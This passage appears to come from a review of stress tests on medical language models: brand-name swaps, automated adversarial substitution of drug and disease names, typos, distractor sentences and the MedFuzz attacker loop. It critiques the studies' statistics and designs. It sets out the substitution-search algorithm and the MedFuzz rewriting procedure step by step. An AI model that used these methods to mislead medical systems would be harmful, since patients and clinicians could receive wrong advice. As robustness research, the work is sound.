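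A user would find this hard to notice. In a sample of 70 names where only the ending was real, Qwen chose the matching definition 41 times but mentioned the ending in 8 of its explanations. Gemini 3 expressed doubt in only 1.8% of the replies in which it treated a fake drug as real. Computing the scores for real drugs requires access to a model's probabilities, so outsiders cannot do it for most leading commercial models.

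### Tablets without snow

Traditional Chinese medicines are a harder test because their names can suggest the wrong ingredients. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai et al., 2025) tested eight models on 220 formulations from China's official pharmacopoeia. The models included GPT-3.5, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and several specialised in Chinese medicine.

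The models first had to list each medicine's ingredients, with no options to choose from. Every model got most of the lists wrong. BianCang, a specialised model, listed only saiga horn for Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients. It also listed liquorice for 153 of the 220 medicines, although only 55 contain it. The first mistake comes from guessing by the medicine's name, and the second from guessing a common herb.

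Li and colleagues then showed the models a name with a list of ingredients and asked whether they matched. Half of the lists were correct, and in the other half the team had replaced 50% of the ingredients at random.

| Model | Correct lists accepted (of 110) | False lists accepted (of 110) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Chinese 8B | 110 | 110 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 76 | 55% |
| HuatuoGPT2 7B | 18 | 4 | 56% |
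| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 Chinese 8B with the pharmacopoeia | 110 | 39 | 82% |

The published percentages imply that Llama answered yes every time and HuatuoGPT2 answered no nearly every time. Giving Llama the relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its accuracy by 32 percentage points, though it still accepted more than a third of the false lists.

The paper's title says that models rely too much on names, but the second test doesn't show this. Its false ingredients were random and unrelated to the name, and a model that always answers yes would fail whatever the medicine was called. The support comes from the examples in the first test, and the paper doesn't report how many errors matched what the name suggests. A better test would offer two false ingredient lists for each misleading name, one with the ingredient the name suggests and one without it. A model that guesses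 from names should accept the first list more often.

### Results on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of RABBITS on models from 2025 or 2026, although its creators set up a public leaderboard for new models. The closest work is *TxAgent* (2025), which describes a system that looks up drug information before answering. Its developers made brand-name and generic-name versions of one set of drug questions and report that the system was more robust than the models they compared it with. When they replaced the names with descriptions, GPT-4o identified the drug 55.8% of the time and TxAgent 60.1%. Current models may well have a smaller gap between brand and generic names than 2024 models did, but that is a guess.

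### What a few points mean in practice

If a service answered 10,000 medication questions a month with GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions, about 960 answers would be wrong even if everyone used generic names. If half the questions used brand names, a drop of 2.94 points on those 5,000 would add about 147 errors, or 15% more. Llama 3 70B's drop would add about 350. Real questions differ from exam questions, so these figures only show the scale.

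If patients ask 4,000 of the brand-name questions and clinicians ask 1,000, patients get about 118 of the 147 additional wrong answers. Patients are also less likely than clinicians to notice these errors.

The errors might also be concentrated in a few drugs. A model that misinterprets one brand name may give the same wrong answer to everyone who takes that product, yet answer correctly about all the others. An average drop of 3 points can hide this, so a tester should also report the results for each drug, starting with those for which a wrong answer is most dangerous.

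## Can misleading drug and disease names be found by search?

A tester can search for misleading names by substituting different drugs or diseases one at a time until the model gives a wrong answer. Unlike replacing "atenolol" with its brand name, "Tenormin", these substitutions change which drug or disease is named. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) automated this search in *Zero-shot sampling of adversarial entities in biomedical question answering*. They published an expanded version later that year, with more medical models and repeated tries on each question.

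The team changed only the answer options, not the patient's vignette. In one example, a 50-year-old woman has a severe headache and vomiting after a wine tasting, and the question asks what is most likely to be elevated. The options are serum creatinine, temperature, creatine phosphokinase (a muscle enzyme) and the correct answer, blood pressure. When the team replaced "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone", a model that had answered correctly chose a wrong option, even though blood pressure was still right.

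### How the search works

The search starts from a question that the model has answered correctly.

1. Software finds the drug and disease names in the answer options and sorts them by type, using a large catalogue of medical terms called UMLS.
2. It picks the wrong option whose name is closest in meaning to the correct one.
3. It replaces that name with another of the same type, taken from a long list. This is the type-consistent substitution.
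4. It puts the changed question to the model.
5. If the answer is now wrong, the search has succeeded. Otherwise it crosses the name off the list and draws another, until it has used up its budget of tries.

To measure closeness in meaning, the software uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to each name. Names with related meanings get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the cosine distance is

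$$h = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team's main embedding, CODER, was built for medical terms. Because the embedding is separate from the tested model, the search needs only that model's answers and also works on commercial models.

The distance then sets the odds of drawing each name. If $k$ is the correct option and $e_j$ is a candidate name, the software draws $e_j$ with probability

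$$p_j = \frac{h(k, e_j)^n}{\sum_i h(k, e_i)^n},$$

where the tester chooses $n$. Suppose the list has only three names.

| Distance from the correct option | n = −2 | n = 0 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 33% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 33% | 76% |

A negative $n$ favours names close to the correct answer, a positive $n$ favours distant ones, and zero gives every name the same chance. The team tried values from −50 to 50, and most of the best had magnitudes between 5 and 30. With only three names, the nearest or furthest would be drawn almost every time at such large powers. In a list of thousands, many names have similar distances, so the draw is more varied.

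### How often did the swaps work?

The questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, and the replacement names came from lists of about 2,300 drugs approved in the United States and about 9,800 diseases. The table shows attack success rates for a single try on questions whose wrong options contain disease names.

| Model and question set | Accuracy before | Random name | Near name | Far name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
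| Flan-T5-xl, MedMCQA | 26.1% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| Flan-T5-xxl, MedQA | 34.5% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 45.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Palmyra-Med 20B, MedMCQA | 62.4% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 11.9% |
| JSL-MedLlama 3 8B, one set only | 77.1% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 11.3% |

The Flan-T5 models and GPT-3.5 are general models, and the other two had extra medical training. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

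Near names usually misled the models more often than random ones did. Part of that advantage comes from the way the team chose $n$. They reported the best of several settings for near names and for far names, and the best of several runs will usually beat a single random draw slightly even if distance has no effect. Flan-T5-xxl's gap of 7.8 points is probably too large to explain this way, but GPT-3.5's gap of 0.2 points between far and random names is too small to show an effect.

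Near names had a smaller advantage over random ones for drugs than for diseases in 13 of the 14 published pairings of a model and a question set. Near drug names misled JSL-MedLlama, the most accurate model, 10.2% of the time, and random ones misled it 10.4% of the time.

With eight tries per question, success rates rose considerably. These are the results for MedQA questions about diseases:

| Model | One random name | Eight random names | Eight near names | Eight far names |
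|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 10.1% | 25.8% | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 8.4% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 24.0% |
| Palmyra-Med 20B | 16.9% | 33.2% | 35.1% | 30.2% |

If each random name had an independent 10.1% chance of misleading Flan-UL2, at least one of eight would succeed about 57% of the time, but the actual figure was 25.8%. So many names mislead the model on some questions, and very few do on others. In the team's tests with up to 100 tries, the success rate likewise climbs quickly and then levels off. *MedFuzz* (2024), which adds misleading information to medical questions over repeated attempts, also found diminishing returns. Having hundreds of names therefore helps an attacker less than independent tries would suggest, and a tester can learn most of what the search will reveal from a small number of tries.

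The team also compared their method with DiscreteZOO, which uses trial swaps to estimate which direction in the embedding will make the model fail. When limited to eight tries, it uses many of them for this estimate. Even with the better of two embeddings, it did worse than near names in the three cases above, by 0.6 points for Palmyra-Med and 9.2 points for Flan-UL2. It did better than near names on some other question sets. For example, it misled MedAlpaca on 42.6% of MedMCQA drug questions, compared with 37.1% for near names.

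### Had the models been guessing?

The highest success rate in the first table, 31.8%, is for Flan-T5-xl, but that model got only 26.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. It is hard to say that a swap damaged the model's knowledge of a disease when its accuracy was already near chance.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options. Every three wrong guesses then come with about one lucky right guess, so if the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of its right answers that are lucky is

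$$\frac{1 - a}{3a}.$$

This gives 94% for Flan-T5-xl, 63% for Flan-T5-xxl, 40% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for JSL-MedLlama. Real models don't guess this evenly, but the differences between these four are large enough to matter.

The attack success rate counts right answers that become wrong but ignores the reverse, so any change that can alter a close decision would produce some successes, even one as harmless as reordering the options. The models ran without randomness in their word choice, so the same prompt gives the same answer, but a slightly different prompt could still change it.

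*MedFuzz* used a significance test to check whether the results in its case studies could be due to chance. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the added information made no difference. Of the five p-values reported, one was below 1/30 and the others were 0.1, 0.16, 0.5 and 0.63. GPT-4 and then the medical co-authors had picked these cases as good illustrations, so even changed answers that look convincing to a reader can be compatible with chance.

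Luck can't explain everything that Xian and colleagues found. Near disease names overturned 18.5% of JSL-MedLlama's right answers, nearly twice the share that could have been lucky. The comparison between near and random names is also fairer than either rate alone, because both started from the same right answers. (JSL-MedLlama's accuracy is high for a model of its size, though, and it may have seen similar questions in training.)

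Lucky guesses would affect the results much less with newer models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% to 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. Luck would account for less than 2% of such a model's right answers on four-option questions, so nearly every flip would need another explanation.

### Does the changed question still have one right answer?

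Suppose an exam question asks which antibiotic a woman with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy can take. The right option is doxycycline, and the wrong ones are amoxicillin, ampicillin and piperacillin, which are all penicillins. A search for names close to doxycycline could well find minocycline, a related drug that her allergy doesn't rule out. If minocycline replaces ampicillin, the question has two right answers, but a model that picks minocycline is still scored as misled.

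So the closer the new name is to the right answer, the more likely it is to be right too. Xian and colleagues give an example in which "diabetes" is added as a wrong option beside the correct answer, "diabetes II". A patient with type 2 diabetes does have diabetes, so a model that picks "diabetes" gives a vague answer but hardly a false one. The software removes exact duplicates of the correct answer, but not synonyms or broader terms. This may also be why near names worked better for diseases than for drugs. A disease list contains many general terms alongside their subtypes, and a list of approved drugs contains fewer.

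The appendix of the expanded version shows six swaps, with a tick beside the model's choice before and after each swap. At least four of the swaps have problems.

| What the question asks for | Swap | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of an athlete's collapse with thickened heart muscle | "Viral infection" → "Muller barth menger syndrome" | None apparent |
| Test for osteomalacia (softened bones) | "Dietary vitamin D2" → "stiripentol" | None apparent, though an epilepsy drug is an odd choice of test |
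| Sign of a different cause for an overactive thyroid | "Fine tremor" → "nonpuerperal galactorrhea" | The new option is arguably right too |
| Treatment for an apparent opioid overdose | "Naltrexone" → "tienilic acid" | The model's first answer was already wrong |
| Drug for Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy | "Icatibant" → "tocilizumab" | The model's first answer was already wrong |
| A sedative | "Zolpidem" → "n-acetylglucosamine" | The swap removed the right answer |

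Galactorrhea is breast milk production unrelated to childbirth. It can point to a pituitary tumour, and some pituitary tumours also overstimulate the thyroid, so a doctor could defend the model's new choice. In the overdose case, the tick before the swap is beside phentolamine, a drug for high blood pressure, although the patient needs naloxone. In the Dravet case, the tick is beside tafamidis, although the correct answer is stiripentol. If these ticks are misprints, the two swaps may be sound. Correcting a misprint would not fix the sedative case, because zolpidem was the only sedative on the list and any answer after the swap would have been wrong.

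Six examples can't show how common such problems are in the full results. A clinician could estimate this fairly quickly by checking a random sample of a hundred successful swaps and counting how many questions still had exactly one right answer. The team's check measured how similar the whole prompt was before and after the swap and found little difference. But changing one name in a long vignette barely affects that measure, even if the change creates a second right answer.

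### Do obscure names mislead models?

Distant names caused a different pattern of errors. A few of them accounted for many of the successes, and they recurred across all the models. Among the drugs these were n-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive tracer for scans. Among the diseases they included rare syndromes in which part of a chromosome is missing. To measure this concentration, the team used the Gini–Simpson index,

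$$1 - \sum_j q_j^2,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of successful swaps that used name $j$. The index is 0 if one name accounts for every success and 0.99 if a hundred names share them equally. It was high for near names and fell sharply for far ones.

Xian and colleagues suggest that distant names mislead models because they are obscure. That may be true, but the concentration of successes in a few names is weak evidence for it. With a large positive $n$, the software keeps drawing names from the edge of the embedding, and the same few names are probably far from most correct answers. Those names would then account for most of the successes because the software tried them most often. Dividing each name's successes by the number of times the software tried it would show whether n-acetylglucosamine is unusually misleading or was just tried more often.

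A replacement name's distance from the original and its obscurity also need separate tests. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), an earlier study outside medicine, replaced answers with names of the same type, of a different type, and of the same type within a chosen range of popularity. A medical version could compare two drugs that are both distant from the original, one well known and one obscure. If only the obscure drug misled the model, rarity would be a likelier cause than distance.

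Matching the type doesn't make a name believable. Stiripentol and vitamin D2 both count as "Chemicals & Drugs", but only vitamin D2 seems plausible in a list of tests for bone disease. *MemToC* (2026), which gives models false answers from software tools, found the same problem with general facts. Wrong answers of the right type, taken from other questions, were often not credible because they also had to fit the subject and period. The researchers therefore built each false answer from the true one. For dates, a near version was 15 to 1,500 days off and a far version at least 18,000 days off. They also left out very famous names, in case a model rejected a false answer only because the name was so familiar. A comparable rule for drugs might require the replacement to share the original's use or form, such as another blood pressure tablet.

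### Why would a changed wrong option affect the right one?

In another example from Xian and colleagues, a 73-year-old man has chest pain on exertion that goes away when he rests. The options are combinations of drugs, each with nitroglycerin as needed:

- A: amlodipine
- B: metoprolol and a statin (the right answer)
- C: metoprolol and ranolazine
- D: amlodipine and a statin

The model first chose B. When the team replaced metoprolol in option C with n-acetylglucosamine, which made C absurd, the model switched to D, even though the wording of B and D had not changed.

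One possible explanation is that the model, like some exam candidates, prefers the option that shares the most parts with the others. Before the swap, B and D are tied because metoprolol, amlodipine and the statin each appear twice. After the swap, metoprolol appears only once, so D shares more with the other options. The team didn't test this, but it would be easy to check. If n-acetylglucosamine replaced amlodipine in option A, the same habit would favour B.

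The team also used Shapley values to study how such errors look in an explanation of the model's answer. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the words of the input. A word's value is the average change in the output from including it, taken over different combinations of the other words. In the open models they examined, the word with the highest value closely tracked the answer the model chose, both before and after the swap. When a swap caused a wrong answer, the explanation therefore supported that answer as well as it had supported the right one.

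Xian and colleagues call these explanations deceptive, which seems a little unfair, because an explanation of what influenced the model *should* change when the answer changes. But a doctor who takes the highlighted words as medical justification will get no warning of the error. Written reasoning can instead omit the likely cause of an error. When *MedFuzz* changed an answer, 10% to 20% of the explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mentioned none of the added information.

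### What if the right answer disappears?

After the swap, the sedative question had no right answer and no option for saying so. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) included such an option in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

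For the other 32, one of the remaining options presumably became acceptable once the best answer was gone. If so, many exam options are wrong only in comparison with a better one, which is another reason to have a clinician check automatic swaps.

Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Right on the originals | Right on the changed questions | Net loss |
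|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 18, 23 and 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The article's text and table disagree about which of the three middle models lost 18, 23 or 25 answers. The article also calls the losses "relative", but they are absolute drops in accuracy, from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38.2 for Llama. Its confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, although the test had 68 questions, so they may come from a different version of the question set. These problems don't change the main result, because a loss of 18 or more answers out of 68 is far too large to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of six is much less certain.

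Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both forms because the medicine is the same, but the two forms set different tasks. The original question only requires a model to find the best of four options, while the changed one requires it to decide that each of the other three is wrong, so it has to know how good an answer must be to count as acceptable. Doctors might also find the changed questions harder, but the study didn't test them. A model could also lose points because "none of the other answers" is rarely right in the exams it learned from.

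The tester could help separate these causes with a control that puts "None of the other answers" in place of a *wrong* option and leaves the right one on the list. A model that avoids the phrase would do well on this version and badly on the original test, while a model that chooses it too readily would do the reverse. Only a model that can tell whether an acceptable answer is present would do well on both.

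Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, which suggests that such training helps when the familiar answer is missing. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### From exam options to patients

Xian and colleagues argue that a clinician using a decision-support system could unknowingly trigger such an error, but doctors rarely give a model four options with exactly one right answer. The closest they come is probably a shortlist, such as "Is this pneumonia, bronchitis or heart failure?" If adding an irrelevant disease to that list changed the model's diagnosis, the error would matter. A tester could measure it with shortlists that doctors have typed.

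Unlike a swapped exam option, a wrong name in the patient's notes, such as "metformin" for metoprolol in a medication list, can change the correct advice. Success rates for swapped exam options therefore don't predict how a model will handle that mistake.

Exam questions also don't always test reasoning. Thapa, Wu and colleagues estimate in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that only 32.8% of the questions in 11 widely used biomedical collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA, need more than one step of reasoning. On the rest, an error after a name is swapped may only show that the model recalls a fact unreliably. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of question would show whether swapped names also cause errors when a model has to weigh several findings about a patient.

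## How much harm do typos and irrelevant details do?

A doctor who types "pateint", or mentions the patient's zodiac sign, has changed nothing about the case, so a good model should keep its answer. Whether models do so depends on which letters are wrong and what the extra detail is about. (Untrue details are a separate problem, because a good model should sometimes object to them.)

### Misspelled words in 2021 and 2026

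The worst typo results come from models much older than today's. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) had models mark every chemical or disease named in the abstracts of research papers. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the real names it finds. They then replaced one letter in each medical word with its neighbour on the keyboard, so that "linoleic acid" became "linoleic avid".

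These keyboard errors cut the scores of models based on BERT, an early language model from 2018, by 43.1% on average. Swapping two neighbouring letters cut them by 34.3%. Both percentages are relative to the original score. For example, BioBERT's score for finding diseases fell from 0.863 to 0.407, a drop of 46 points, or 53%.

Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *BioPulse-QA*. They asked four models questions about recent drug labels, trial records and clinical guidelines, then repeated some questions with spelling and punctuation errors and reworded others. The table shows the change in F1, in hundredths, first for typos and then for paraphrases.

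| Model | Drug labels | Clinical trials | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / +2 | +1 / 0 | 0 / +2 |
| o1 | 0 / −8.5 | 0 / +5 | 0 / −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 / +1 | −1 / +7 | 0 / +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / +0.5 | −6 / −8 | −5 / −7 |

Typos made no difference in 8 of the 12 comparisons, and only the smallest model lost more than a point. Paraphrases changed scores much more, both up and down. Some of that change may come from the scoring, since F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses marks. Models also sometimes replied "Not Available" when the answer was in the document, and a paraphrase might make that more or less likely.

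It's tempting to conclude that models became immune to typos between 2021 and 2026, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show this:

- **The task.** Araujo and colleagues misspelled the very words that the models had to find. In BioPulse-QA, the errors were in the question, and the model also had the source document with everything spelled correctly.
- **The amount of damage.** The keyboard errors affected about 36% of all the words and symbols in the text. Bhattarai and colleagues call their errors minor but don't give a rate.
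- **The models.** The 2021 models were far smaller, and the team had trained them for this one task on clean text. When it added misspelled copies to the training text, BioBERT's score on misspelled diseases rose from 0.407 to 0.755, with no loss on clean text.

The last result suggests that much of the 2021 fragility came from a lack of misspelled medical words in the training data. Modern language models are trained on huge amounts of untidy text, which probably helps. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4's score stayed at 0.84 even with three character errors. A few typos in a question therefore probably do little harm to large models, at least from 2024 onwards.

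### Heavier damage

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested much heavier damage than a few slips. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT had up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about a medical note. The text contained typos, homophones (such as "heel" for "heal") or deleted words, each at three levels. Typos and deletions went up to 50%, and homophones up to 30%. (Joshi also cites an estimate that about 14% of health search queries contain any typo at all.)

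The study's main figure is that 151 of 270 results, or 56%, were stable or improved. But the 270 results include the same outputs several times, once for each scoring method. A second breakdown has 72 results, which matches the number of combinations of model, task, type of damage and level of damage.

| Damage | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
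| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleted words did the most harm, but that row is the weakest evidence about robustness because deletion can easily change a text's meaning. If someone deletes "gallbladder" from an abstract about gallbladder disease, a doctor might not be able to recover the missing information either. Some of these drops may therefore not reflect a weakness in the model.

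The improvements are also less encouraging than they look. In one example, the official label for an abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. When typos garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label and was marked correct. But gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the first answer was arguably right too. The score rose because the typo hid a relevant word.

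Alkaeed tested rewording instead, with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on MedMCQA. The paper concludes that models usually handle simple word substitutions but often fail when the order of a sentence changes or the context is misleading. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a barrel chest and a productive cough. With new vocabulary, the model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but broke the required output format. It switched to fluid on the lungs when the sentences were reordered.

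We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the method for choosing synonyms is a bit worrying. Software replaces each medical term with the closest match, and the paper's examples include replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. A sentence such as "auscultation reveals wheezing" would still make sense after this swap, but others might not, and a model's mistake on a garbled sentence is weak evidence of fragility.

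### One wrong letter can change the patient

Most typos in ordinary words are harmless, but a typo in a drug name, a dose or a negation can cause serious harm. These examples are invented.

| What the doctor meant | What the doctor typed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a cough" | "The pateint has a cough" | None |
| "amoxicillin" | "amoxicilin" | None, if the model recognises the drug |
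| "quinine" | "quinidine" | Names a different real drug |
| "0.5 mg" | "5 mg" | Multiplies the dose by ten |
| "no chest pain" | "now chest pain" | Reports a pain that the patient doesn't have |
| "afebrile" | "febrile" | Gives a fever to a patient without one |

The first two typos preserve the meaning, but each of the other four creates a falsified detail that a spelling checker would not flag. As with any falsified detail, the model can catch the error only if something else reveals it, such as a dose far above the normal range or a recorded temperature of 36.8 °C beside the word "febrile".

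Average accuracy over random typos hides errors on the few that fall on a drug name, a dose or a negation. Suppose 1,000 notes contain one typo each, and 20 of the typos are of this kind. A model that gets those 20 notes wrong and the other 980 right scores 98%.

The studies above show little about how the harm from a typo depends on the kind of word it affects. Araujo and colleagues misspelled only medical words, so their result doesn't show the effect of typos in ordinary ones. Joshi found that answers to questions about medical notes tended to get worse as a larger share of the damaged words were medical terms. But the study's stated rule was to change only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which leaves out numerals and probably the word "no". Neither Joshi nor Bhattarai and colleagues report separate results for doses or negations. A tester could fill this gap fairly cheaply by placing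 one typo at a time in each kind of word and having a clinician decide the right response.

### How MedFuzz misleads a model with patient details

Unlike typos, irrelevant details are spelled correctly and make sense. *MedFuzz* uses one model to add patient characteristics, such as income, occupation, habits or country of origin, to a MedQA question until another model gets it wrong. Exam writers have guidelines against using these details to steer candidates by stereotype, so the original questions rarely test whether stereotypes can sway a model.

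1. The target answers the original question, explains its reasoning, and rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5. The attack goes ahead only if the answer is right.
2. The attacker, which knows the right answer, reads the reasoning and the ratings. It plans which characteristics to add and then rewrites the question. Its instructions forbid changing the right answer or adding real evidence for a wrong one.
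3. The target answers the new version, with no memory of the old one.
4. If the target is still right, the attacker reviews why it failed and tries again, up to five times.

*MedFuzz* used GPT-4 as the attacker and ran the process five times on 1,181 questions. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open medical models, all from 2024 or earlier. After five tries, GPT-4 and Claude still scored about as well as the average human exam candidate, whose score *MedFuzz* gives as 76.6%. On the unaltered exam, earlier work had measured GPT-4 at 90.2% with elaborate prompts, and GPT-3.5 at 60.2%.

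Some of the drop in accuracy after an attack would happen even if the added details had no effect. The models ran at temperature 1.0, so their answers could vary between attempts, and the attack stops at the first wrong answer. If a model answers a certain question correctly 95% of the time, its chance of being right five times in a row is $0.95^5$, or about 77%, so an attacker who added only harmless filler would still "succeed" about 23% of the time.

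### Was it the details or just chance?

*MedFuzz* addresses this problem for single cases with a permutation test. Write $\hat{p}_0$ for the model's estimated probability of choosing the right answer to the original question, and $\hat{p}_a$ for the same probability after the attack. The size of the effect is

$$\hat{d} = |\hat{p}_a - \hat{p}_0|.$$

The attacker then writes 30 control versions. Each keeps the sentence structure and word count of the added text but substitutes other characteristics. For example, parents who "are immigrants from a region where HbC is more prevalent" (HbC is a variant of haemoglobin) become "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent". Each control $i$ has its own effect $\hat{d}_i$, and the p-value is the share of controls whose effect is at least as large as the attack's:

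$$p = \frac{\text{number of controls with } \hat{d}_i \geq \hat{d}}{30}.$$

Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.30, so $\hat{d}$ is 0.50. If 3 of the 30 controls shift the probability by 0.50 or more, the p-value is 0.10. If none do, the p-value is below 1/30, the strongest result 30 controls can give.

The test is a good way to find out whether the content of the details mattered, rather than just the added length. But it is somewhat biased in the attack's favor, because the attacker may have tried several versions and stopped at the one that worked, while each control is a single attempt. It would be fairer to give the controls the same number of tries. The researchers also applied the test only to a few chosen cases, so it doesn't correct the overall accuracy figures.

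### Zodiac signs and other people's illnesses

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, used much more obviously irrelevant details. For each MedQA question, GPT-4o took a medical term from a wrong option and wrote a sentence that either used the term in a non-medical sense, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer", or attributed the condition to another person or an animal, such as the patient's aunt or her fish. The team calls the result MedDistractQA.

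| Type of model | Average fall, non-medical sense | Average fall, bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Open, with medical training | 10.0% | 9.0% |

Losses for individual models ranged from 1.3% to 17.9%. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which reason at length before answering, were among the most robust. Medical training made no significant difference overall.

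Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect either. By contrast, a one-line warning cut adoption of the invented syndromes and tests by a third. Perhaps the instruction failed because the models misclassified the irrelevant details as clues.

One of GPT-4o's answers supports this explanation. In the question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model has to choose the features of the virus responsible. In the added sentence, the patient jokes about a novel with a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o called this a hint and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, even though it wrote that the virus it was referring to doesn't usually infect the urinary tract.

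This answer is silly but fairly natural in an exam, where question writers rarely include a sentence for no reason. A model that treats every sentence as a clue would do well on the original MedQA and badly on this version. Real consultations contain plenty of small talk, so this approach could cause errors there too, but the exam setting may explain part of the drop.

Each distracting sentence in the test also contains a term from a wrong option. Patients' small talk would seldom mention one of the diagnoses under consideration, so its average harm is probably lower than these figures. Testing irrelevant sentences that contain no term from the options would show how much lower.

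Material added to help a model can also distract it. When Vishwanath and colleagues gave models extracts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, the effect ranged from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%, depending on the model.

### Would people have changed their minds too?

A doctor's advice might also shift with the tone of a message, so a change in a model's answer is more informative when compared with how doctors respond to the same message. *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 study from MIT, altered patient messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, slang, dramatic language and missing gender markers. According to MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the typos and spaces imitate patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and uncertain wording imitates patients with health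 anxiety.

A study of more than 6,700 clinical scenarios found that minor changes to prompts led to 7% to 9% more advice to manage at home instead of seeking care, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *when minor variations in prompts lead to problematic outputs* (2025). That figure combines all nine changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of typos alone. If typos contribute to it, patients who struggle with written English would bear much of the harm.

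*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with people's. Its 800 texts include original cases and versions with the gender swapped or removed, with hedging or more colourful language, or in a new format. For every text, GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med answered three yes-or-no questions: can the patient manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource? Thirty-six medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered these questions. Three students answered for each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

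The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models, which almost never did. The average gap was about 37%, presumably in percentage points. This makes the 7% to 9% shift harder to judge. If a model sends nearly everyone to a clinic, a few more recommendations to stay home may not be bad advice. The problem is that the spelling or tone of the message affects who gets them.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the changed one:

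$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Here $a$ is the answer to the original text and $b$ is the answer to the changed text. The paper treats higher values as a sign of greater stability, but this interpretation can be wrong when nearly all the answers are the same.

| Invented respondent | "Yes" to managing at home, before and after | Answers that changed | Mutual information |
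|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 100 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Students | 50 of 100 | 20 (10 each way) | 0.28 |

The hypothetical model never changes its answer, yet it scores half as high as the students, who changed theirs in a fifth of cases. The real models were almost as fixed on two of the three questions, nearly always answering "no" to managing at home and "yes" to more resources. The students' higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they were more consistent. A count of changed answers would be easier to interpret, provided it allowed for how often the same model gives different answers to an identical text, or two students disagree about one. The students agreed only moderately with each other even on the original cases.

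Changes of format, by contrast, affected the students more than the models. GPT-4 turned exam vignettes into conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient, then summarised what the patient had said. When given the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed.

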